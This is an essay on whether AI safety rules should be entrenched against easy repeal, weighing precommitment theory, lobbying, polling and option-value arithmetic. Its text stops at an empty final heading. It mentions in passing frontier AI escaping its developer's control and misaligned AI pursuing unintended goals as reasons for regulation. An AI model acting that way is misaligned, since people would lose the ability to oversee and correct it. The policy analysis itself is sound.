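# Entrenching AI Safety Rules Versus Preserving Democratic Correctability

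## What does it mean to entrench an AI safety rule?

An AI safety rule is a duty on companies that build AI systems, meant to keep those systems from causing serious harm. Some of these duties are set by law, and others are public promises by the companies. The current debate is mostly about the few developers of the most capable systems, called frontier models, because only a very capable system could break into well-defended computer networks, escape its developer's control, or give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

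Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change or repeal than an ordinary law passed by simple majority. People who agree on what AI companies should have to do can still disagree about how easily a later majority should be able to change those requirements.

### What the rules require

A testing duty requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities and disclose the results. Under the US executive order on AI of October 2023, a developer whose training run used more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report its safety tests to the federal government. That figure is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's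 Office of Emergency Services. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's safeguards. Six US companies agreed to work with an outside auditor in a White House accord in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before it trains or releases a model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body in September 2023. Limits on training go further, since they restrict the making of the model itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Claude developer Anthropic, called for legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their successors without human involvement. According to a Japanese summary of the essay, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026),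 a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.

A duty's strictness does not determine how long it lasts. A legislature can ban all training above a compute threshold by statute, and next year's legislature can repeal the ban by one vote. A mild reporting duty written into a constitution can last a century.

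### Democratic correctability

Democratic correctability is the ability of a later majority to change or repeal a rule by lawful means, within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. A rule fails the first condition if a majority can escape it only by breaking the constitution. It fails the second if the majority must wait for a convention held every twenty years. A treaty rule may fail the third if leaving the treaty brings trade penalties so heavy that no government would use its right to leave.

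Correctability comes in degrees, and entrenchment lowers it without necessarily eliminating it. Suppose repealing a rule takes a three-fifths vote of the legislature. The rule is entrenched because repeal needs a supermajority (a required share of votes above one half), but the legislature can still repeal it within a single session if opinion shifts broadly enough.

How much entrenchment adds also depends on how hard ordinary repeal already is. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Those are comfortable majorities, but they are well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto when every member votes, and the Senate majority is short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill. They add, citing Politico,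 that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed it, many later majorities might want to repeal it and fail. It still would not count as entrenched, because passing it means clearing the same hurdles.

### Who must agree to undo a rule

The legal forms that a safety rule can take differ most usefully in whose agreement a reformer needs to get rid of it. From the weakest protection to the strongest:

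| Form | Who must agree to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company's own leadership | A developer's published safety policy |
| Executive order | The sitting president | The 2023 US order on AI |
| Ordinary statute | A simple majority of the legislature, in many systems with the executive's signature | California's SB 53 |
| Voter-made statute | The voters again, or the legislature within limits that the measure sets | A California ballot initiative |
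| Constitutional clause | Usually a supermajority, often with ratification by voters or states | An amendment to the US Constitution |
| Eternity clause | Nobody, while the constitution lasts | Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law |

A company's promise ranks last, just below an executive order, because the company can release itself from it. This holds even though a president can revoke an order alone, while a company usually needs a board vote to change its promise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety document, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company but gets no veto from this requirement.

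Constitutional clauses vary widely in how hard they are to change. Amending the US Constitution usually requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and ratification by 38 of the 50 states. California's voters can amend their state constitution by a simple majority, so a clause there may be easier to remove than an ordinary federal statute. An eternity clause forbids amending certain constitutional provisions, no matter how large the majority. Germany's protects human dignity and the democratic and federal order, and can be lawfully bypassed only by adopting a new constitution.

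Treaties, independent bodies and trusts fall outside this ranking because each divides the power to undo a rule among different people. A government needs other states' agreement to rewrite a treaty, but many treaties let it leave on its own after giving notice. An independent body usually rests on an ordinary statute, so the legislature can abolish it. Its officials are harder to remove, often because they have for-cause removal protection, a legal bar on dismissing them except for stated misconduct or neglect. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers under a founding document, and whoever the document names, or in some cases a court, can change its terms.

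### Rule, institution or procedure

After choosing a legal form, lawmakers must still decide what to entrench. They could entrench a substantive rule, such as a ban on training above a compute threshold without prior tests. They could instead entrench an institution, such as an agency that can block dangerous models and that writes and revises the tests itself. A third option is to entrench a procedure for making rules, such as a requirement that any weakening of the tests pass two votes held a year apart. The last two options leave the technical content open to revision and protect only the institution or process that revises it.

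Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows the difference, although nobody has entrenched it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Much of the revision concerned substance. The February text defined one threshold, meant to identify when AI dramatically speeds up AI research, as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, the company revised the threshold again and conceded in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The institutions changed less, though the Trust gained the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. The wording of the procedure for changing the policy was the same in July as in February.

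### Four commitments without entrenchment

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Congress did not vote on either step. The Trump administration has since addressed part of the same subject in a 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Its section on the secure deployment of frontier models gives the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security a 60-day deadline. A later president could revoke that order just as quickly.

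In Europe, a statute took longer to loosen. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, the Parliament and the member states agreed, and the amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The same law also tightened the Act by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

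In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, saying that a company which stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

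Anthropic's old pledge was looser than many readers believed. From the second version on, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *responsible scaling policy v3* that readers could easily have taken the pledge as unilateral and binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The blogger thezvi criticized the change more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them made later coordination between companies and governments harder. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that openness about the company's constraints was better than a commitment it would not follow in practice.

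Anthropic's two remaining pledges to delay cover only "highly capable" models. One applies while the company has a clear lead, and the other applies when all its serious competitors already have strong safeguards. In November 2026 the company slowed down anyway, moving the start of its next model's training from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he presents the company's measures as voluntary, so the company could also choose to end the delay.

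The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has never been legally binding. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026. Each company is to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and that its measures may one day become law. The text does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

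The administration followed it up on 4 October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. CNA mentions no penalty for missing a date.

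### The dispute

Supporters of entrenchment take such cases as a warning. They argue that a safety rule matters most when it is burdensome to keep, which is also when a government or a company has the strongest reason to drop it. If one lapse could lead to a catastrophe that no later vote can repair, they say, at least some rules should lie beyond the reach of a simple majority. Opponents reply that entrenched rules let past generations govern living people who never consented to those rules, which is the dead-hand objection. They add that today's lawmakers may write technical mistakes into the rules, and that citizens stop regarding a law as theirs once they cannot revise it. The two sides may also disagree about whether a particular change is backsliding or correction. The European legislators who postponed the high-risk duties, for example, used the power that entrenchment would have taken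 from them. Some people take a middle position and look for rules that nobody can drop in a hurry but that a majority can still change after it has had time to think.

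## Why would a democracy limit its own power to repeal a safety rule?

The Anthropic board member who did not want the company tied to the mast was alluding to the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him however much he begs. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story the standard illustration of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) treats precommitment as a sensible method for people who know they are weak. It also suggests in passing that a democracy might precommit by voting only every few years, which protects the electorate from its own impulses.

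The case for entrenching an AI safety rule has the same form. Today's legislature expects a later one to face an alarming advance by a foreign rival, or a very persuasive industry, and to repeal a rule it would have kept on reflection. So today's legislature makes the rule harder to repeal.

### Can a country tie itself to the mast?

Elster came to doubt that countries bind themselves. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, which opens his later book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He adds that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, also put wax in the rowers' ears. One person can have a part that plans and a part that gives in, but in a country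 the people who want a rule and the people who want to repeal it are usually different people, and neither group has a special claim to represent the country's better judgment. A Congress that entrenched an audit requirement in 2027 would mostly bind its opponents and successors.

Another defence of precommitment does not assume that people are weak-willed. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how a constitution ratified two centuries ago can be compatible with the consent of the governed. His answer, as Kis (2009) reconstructs it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that individuals cannot decide anything together until they have settled on a procedure. If the procedure were open to challenge at every vote, the losers could contest every result. Protecting it from easy change therefore gives later majorities a power they would otherwise lack.

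The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that this is not really precommitment, because choosing a procedure does not rule out any particular decision, whereas Ulysses ruled one out. The distinction matters for AI because Holmes's argument covers rules about who votes and how a vote becomes law, but does not cover a ban on training above a compute threshold, since a legislature can govern itself with or without one.

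Waldron also objected that panics are short, so a delay would be enough to outlast them and would leave the majority in charge. He added that a later majority that disagrees with an earlier one has usually weighed the matter in good faith and reached a different conclusion, not been overcome by passion. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) raises the same difficulty by asking his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

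Kis argues that even if nobody is irrational, a people has reason to commit itself to one procedure over another if that procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions. He thinks representative government is more likely to do so than direct popular votes. The same standard seems right for AI rules. Supporters of entrenchment need to show only that repeal by simple majority tends to go wrong in some predictable way, not that later majorities will be irrational. They have two main arguments for this.

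### A promise the government will want to break

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government can do worse by making the best available decision at every moment than by following a fixed rule, even when it is well informed and its aims never change. For example, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain might announce that it will build no dams there. But people know that once houses stand there, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it later became a standard argument for independent central banks.

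Suppose a government announces that, from 2029, no developer may release an AI model without safeguards that take two years to build. A developer has to decide in 2027 whether to build them. By 2029 a foreign rival has pulled ahead, as everyone expected, and the government comes under pressure to waive the rule. The payoffs below are invented.

| Outcome | Developer's gain | Country's gain |
|---|---|---|
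| Developer builds the safeguards and releases on time | 6 | 10 |
| Developer skips them and the government enforces the rule | 0 | 2 |
| Developer skips them and the government waives the rule | 10 | 5 |

If the developer has skipped the safeguards, the government will waive the rule in 2029, because 5 is better than 2. The developer can work this out in 2027, so it skips the safeguards and gains 10 instead of 6, while the country ends up with 5. If the government had been unable to waive the rule, the developer would have faced a choice between 6 and 0, built the safeguards, and left the country with 10.

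Kydland and Prescott's general version has two periods. Call the government's later policy π₂, the private decisions in the two periods x₁ and x₂, and the social objective S. Write X₁ and X₂ for the functions that give those private decisions. A government that chooses its later policy when the time comes will satisfy

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made in advance has an extra term on the left-hand side:

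∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

That term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do beforehand. By the second period, x₁ is already in the past, so the government leaves the term out, and people who foresee this adjust their behavior. Something similar may have happened in Europe. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties in July 2026, any company that had put off preparing for them was better off than those that had prepared.

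The argument applies only to a retreat that people can foresee. If the rival's advance comes as a surprise, or tests show that the safeguards do not work, a government that relaxes the rule may simply be responding to new information. The binding rule in the table also improves the outcome only because the developer responds to it. A foreign rival not bound by the rule might respond by speeding up. Kydland and Prescott also assume an agreed social objective, which is a strong assumption for AI policy.

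Kydland and Prescott suggested a fairly modest remedy, which was to make policy rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations", for instance by having rules that Congress passes take effect only after two years. They did not ask for a supermajority. The emergency exception is a problem for AI safety rules, because a government under pressure would call a rival's breakthrough an emergency.

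Someone must also hold the government to the rule. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks what could bind a government as the ropes bound Ulysses to the mast, and why a popular president would obey a law that blocked his plans. He finds the same puzzle in a government's promise not to bail out reckless banks. Even if the AI rule is written into a constitution, courts still have to enforce it and officials still have to obey the courts.

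### Who gains from repeal

Even without foreign competition, industry lobbying could lead legislators to repeal a rule that benefits most people. Suppose that repeal would save five developers $200 million a year each and cost 250 million adults $5 a year each in added risk. The country would lose $1.25 billion a year to save $1 billion. Yet each developer could justify a large lobbying budget, while few adults would spend an afternoon fighting repeal over $5, so legislators would hear mostly from the developers. On this argument, entrenchment protects the majority from representatives who might otherwise repeal the rule against its interests.

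The AI industry has the money to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund, punished candidates who favoured regulation and gave money to allies in both parties.

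Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, though Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the November general election, Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

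The capture argument could still be right despite these defeats. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but might earn some goodwill. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may also quietly drop a bill, which wouldn't show up in election results. The spending is good evidence that the industry could pay for a repeal campaign, but much weaker evidence that the campaign would work.

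### Would repeal defy the majority?

The capture argument also requires that voters want to keep the rules. Americans favour AI regulation by wide margins. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found the most support, on a question about a single duty. Support held up when Gallup (2025) and Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) set safety against speed or innovation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found majorities in both parties for mandatory standards. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) found that 61% of Georgia's Republicans wanted the government to do more. That result is harder to discount than Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), since Demand Progress campaigns for AI regulation.

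| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as quickly as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Should companies "be required to prove their systems are safe" before public release? | 76% yes, 12% no |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% public, 19% innovation |
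| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or a deregulatory approach? | Majorities in both parties for standards |
| Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults | Should companies have to disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems? | 89% in favour |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 1,000 likely Georgia voters | Should the government do more to regulate AI, or should companies regulate themselves? | Nearly 70% for government |

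None of these questions was about repealing a rule already in force. The closest comes from another Demand Progress poll, of 2,257 likely voters, reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). In that poll, 68% of independents and 61% of Democrats said that a Democrat in Congress who favoured a bill barring states from regulating AI would be less likely to get their support. The article gives no Republican figure for that question, and blocking state laws is not quite the same as repealing a federal law.

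Voters also have doubts about who should do the regulating. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), 57% of 2,840 voters wanted significant regulation, but when asked who should be responsible for AI safety, 43% chose the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. Repealing every safety duty would very probably go against majority opinion as it stood in 2026, but replacing one unpopular rule with a looser one might not.

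Public opinion could also shift quickly if a Chinese developer took the lead in AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

The two arguments for entrenchment address different situations. Entrenchment protects voters from their representatives if Congress tries to repeal a rule that voters still support, but it overrides voters if they change their own minds. In the second case, a 2026 poll shows only what voters thought before they changed their minds. Supporters can cite the 80% as the majority they are defending, but not also as proof that they will never have to overrule a majority.

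### What a lower risk of repeal buys

A risk of repeal that looks tolerable in any single term adds up fairly quickly. If a rule has a 20% chance of repeal in each two-year term, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If entrenchment cuts the risk to 5% a term, that chance rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%. Over twenty years, the rule's chance of surviving is 11% without entrenchment and 60% with it.

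The calculation assumes that every term carries the same risk of repeal. If the risk is concentrated in one term, the rule is less likely to survive. Four terms at 5% and one at 80% also average 20%, but the rule would survive all five only 16% of the time. That may be the better model if supporters mainly fear a single crisis, such as a rival's breakthrough. However, some rules may become routine and face little risk. If half of all rules faced none and the other half faced 40% a term, the average at the start would again be 20%, but 54% of the rules would last ten years. The drop from 20% to 5% is also an assumption, and only the record of real entrenched rules can show how large the effect is.

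### The same protection for a bad rule

By the same arithmetic, entrenchment raises a mistaken rule's chance of lasting ten years from 33% to 77%. If *q* is the probability that the rule is good, *G* the benefit of keeping a good rule and *L* the loss from keeping a bad one, entrenchment is worthwhile only when *q* · *G* is greater than (1 − *q*) · *L*. If a bad rule does twice as much harm as a good one does good, lawmakers should be more than two-thirds sure that the rule is good before they entrench it. Irreversible harm would change these weights.

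Supporters can answer that entrenchment protects good rules more than bad ones. They can argue that an obvious mistake loses support in every party, so even a supermajority will eventually form to repeal it, while a few firms lobbying for their own benefit will struggle to assemble one. This is plausible for a rule that turns out to be useless to everybody, but much less so for a captured rule, one that an industry has shaped to suit itself, because somebody will fight to keep it. If repeal takes 60 votes in a chamber of 100, a company that profits from the rule needs to win over only 41 members to keep it, compared with the 50 needed to block an ordinary repeal.

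A safety rule could easily have such a beneficiary. Large developers can absorb the cost of audits and licences that might put a smaller competitor out of business. Voters seem aware of this. In Verasight's July survey, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Opponents of regulation could also entrench rules of their own, such as a ban on state AI laws.

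Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* opens with Spinoza, who cited the Persians in chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel to defend laws that even a king cannot repeal. The same chapter of Daniel shows how officials can capture such a law for their own ends, which is an old danger. Jealous officials persuade King Darius to forbid prayer to anyone but the king for thirty days, knowing that Daniel will disobey. Darius spends a day looking for a way to save Daniel, finds none, and sends him to the lions.

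A waiting period would not have helped Daniel either, but in general it gives a rule's beneficiaries less power to block repeal than a supermajority requirement does, because a majority that still wants repeal when the period ends can pass it. Waldron and the two economists both reached the idea of delay from quite different starting points. Its weakness is that an industry with $125 million can keep lobbying for two years.

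## Does the irreversibility of an AI catastrophe justify binding future majorities?

Wrongly keeping an AI safety rule and wrongly repealing one may have very different costs. If a government keeps a limit on training that nobody needs, people go without some useful products until a later government lifts it. If it repeals a limit that people did need, and an AI system then kills everyone, no later government will exist to restore it. Supporters of entrenchment build an argument on this asymmetry:

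1. Repealing a needed safety rule could cause a permanent catastrophe.
2. Keeping a needless rule costs only the benefits lost until a later majority lifts it.
3. Lawmakers should guard more carefully against a permanent error than against a temporary one.
4. Repeal should therefore be harder than retention.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, defend something close to premise 1. They point out that governments have usually adapted to new technology only after a disaster. The United States, for example, created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that such a response may come too late for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), because people may be unable to recover from a disaster caused by a system more intelligent than they are.

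Premise 1 covers fewer rules than it seems to. A legislature can reinstate a rule it has repealed, so the repeal does permanent damage only if something irreversible happens in the meantime. Repealing a ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work) could cause such damage, since nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. Repealing a duty to report incidents within 15 days is much less likely to do so. Two years without reports would leave regulators unaware of some accidents, but the next legislature could restore the duty.

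A deeper problem with Premise 2 is that entrenchment makes it less true. Supporters call restriction the safer error because a majority can correct it, but a needless rule is a temporary mistake only if a later majority can repeal it. The harder lawmakers make repeal, the longer the mistake lasts, and under an eternity clause it lasts as long as the constitution.

### What option value supports

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows what preserving it is worth. Cutting down a redwood forest is effectively permanent, so they argued that it is worth paying something to wait for better information. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option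 value. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on risk aversion.

Here is an AI version with invented numbers. A developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. The model has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it would bring benefits worth 20 a year. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would still bring benefits worth 20 in the first year, but criminals would use it to do harm worth 200 in the second. Tests will show which kind of model it is by the start of the second year.

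| Government's decision | If harmless (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow publication now | 40 | −180 | −4 |
| Ban publication for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban it for a year, then decide | 20 | 0 | 16 |

For the general case, let θ stand for the unknown fact, here whether the model is dangerous. Let B₂(1, θ) be the second-year value of having the model public and B₂(0, θ) the value of not having it public. E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives option value as

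E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The first term is the expected value if the government learns the truth and then picks the better option, which is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16. The second term is the expected value if it has to choose before it learns the truth. Publication then has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200 = −24, so the government keeps the ban and gets 0. The option value is the difference, 16. It can never be negative, because a government that learns more can still make the choice it would have made anyway.

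Fisher adds that waiting has this value only if the decision maker learns something while waiting and can still act on it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* concludes that waiting is better than committing to preserve a forest forever whenever development might turn out to be worth more. In the table, a ban that no majority can lift is worth 0, while one that a majority can lift after a year is worth 16. Option value is therefore a good reason to pass a cautious rule today, but it does little to justify making the rule permanent.

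The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to regulation generally. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent a harm later when the harm is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood. The one-year ban buys such an option, and in exchange the public gives up the 20 in benefits it would have had in the first year.

### The missing premise

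The table assumes that the government will act on the test results. Entrenchment makes sense only if there is a substantial chance that it will not. The argument for entrenchment therefore also depends on the premise that later majorities will tend to err towards repeal.

Suppose lawmakers protect the publication ban with a supermajority requirement that prevents every mistaken repeal but also blocks half of the justified ones. The ban is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8. An ordinary ban is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 if the later majority always decides correctly. If that majority would allow a dangerous model with probability *r*, the ordinary ban's value falls by 0.2 × *r* × 200 = 40*r*, so it is worth less than the protected ban once *r* exceeds 20%.

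Foreign competition and industry lobbying are two reasons to expect such errors. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, calls the wider tendency "presentism", a bias in democratic lawmaking towards people alive now.

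Presentism gives more reason to expect that legislatures will pass too few safety rules than that they will repeal the ones they pass. Once a rule exists, other forces tend to keep it in place. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the research institute LawAI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that regulatory regimes persist more than people expect and that changing course can be difficult and costly. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. If they are right that regulation persists, legislatures already keep many needless rules without any entrenchment. A later majority will also have seen evidence that the original lawmakers lacked, which should improve its decision unless pressure or money distorts it.

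### How likely does the danger have to be?

The same comparison works for any rule. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the catastrophic loss, and *B* the benefit lost by keeping a needless rule. Let *a* be the amount by which entrenchment lowers the chance that a legislature repeals a needed rule, and *b* the amount by which it raises the chance that a legislature keeps a needless one. Entrenchment is worthwhile if

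*p* × *L* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *b*.

As an illustration, take *L* = 1,000, *B* = 20, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. These values are invented too.

| Chance of danger (*p*) | Expected gain from entrenchment | Expected cost | Entrench? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.76 | 7.97 | No |
| 2% | 4 | 7.84 | No |
| 3% | 6 | 7.76 | No |
| 5% | 10 | 7.6 | Yes |

On these invented values, entrenchment would be justified only if the probability of catastrophe were above about 3.8%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among specialists in the field and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record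 of predicting events. Only the AI Impacts median is high enough to justify entrenchment.

In the formula, *p* is the chance that a disaster will follow if a legislature repeals one particular rule. These estimates concern the chance of disaster from AI as a whole, so none of them can be used directly as *p*. A 5% chance of extinction, for example, does not mean a 5% chance that an audit requirement would prevent it. Winter and Bullock also note that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. If a foreign laboratory would cause the same catastrophe anyway, keeping the domestic rule would not prevent it.

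Both sets of estimates are also several years old, and AI has advanced since. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some leading laboratories now report that AI writes a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems. Winter and Bullock see this as an early form of recursive self-improvement. This is a reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner, but weak evidence about whether such systems would harm people or whether developers could stop them.

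Perhaps nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and it names artificial intelligence as a possible example. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would favour entrenching AI safety rules if the worst result of repealing them is extinction and the worst result of keeping them is a slower economy. But it gives a one-in-a-billion danger the same weight as an even chance, which makes it hard to accept as a basis for constitutional law.

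People argue about *p* far more than about *a*, although *a* matters just as much. At *p* = 5%, lowering *a* from 0.2 to 0.15 reduces the expected gain to 7.5, slightly below the expected cost of 7.6. Entrenchment also cannot prevent more wrongful repeals than would otherwise happen, so if the presidential veto and the Senate's 60-vote hurdle already keep the chance of wrongful repeal at 10%, *a* cannot exceed 0.1. The expected gain at *p* = 5% is then at most 5, below the cost.

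### When the loss has no limit

Some people would reject *L* = 1,000 as far too low, because extinction would destroy everything people value now and everything later generations might have valued. Raising *L* lowers the probability required for the argument to hold. If *L* is one million and the other values are unchanged, a chance of about 1 in 25,000 is enough.

If *L* is infinite, any chance above zero that a rule will matter, even one in a trillion, is enough to justify constitutional protection, provided that entrenchment prevents even a few wrongful repeals. The calculation would also stop distinguishing good designs from bad ones, because a two-thirds requirement and an eternity clause would both have infinite expected value even if one prevented ten times as many wrongful repeals as the other.

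Comparing AI's risks with its benefits also gives no answer if both are infinite. Winter and Bullock accept the argument from infinite loss in theory, but they are not convinced that the risks are "more infinite" than the benefits, since a powerful system might prevent a nuclear war or a global pandemic that would otherwise have happened.

One can regard extinction as a unique kind of loss without treating it as infinitely bad. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) distinguishes option value from the idea that some losses are irreversible because nothing else is the same kind of thing as what was lost, such as a species or a pristine landscape. On his account, such goods are not infinitely valuable, and their uniqueness alone does not determine what a government should do. Lawmakers considering an AI rule therefore still have to ask how likely the loss is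 and how much the rule would reduce the risk.

### Permanent losses from delay

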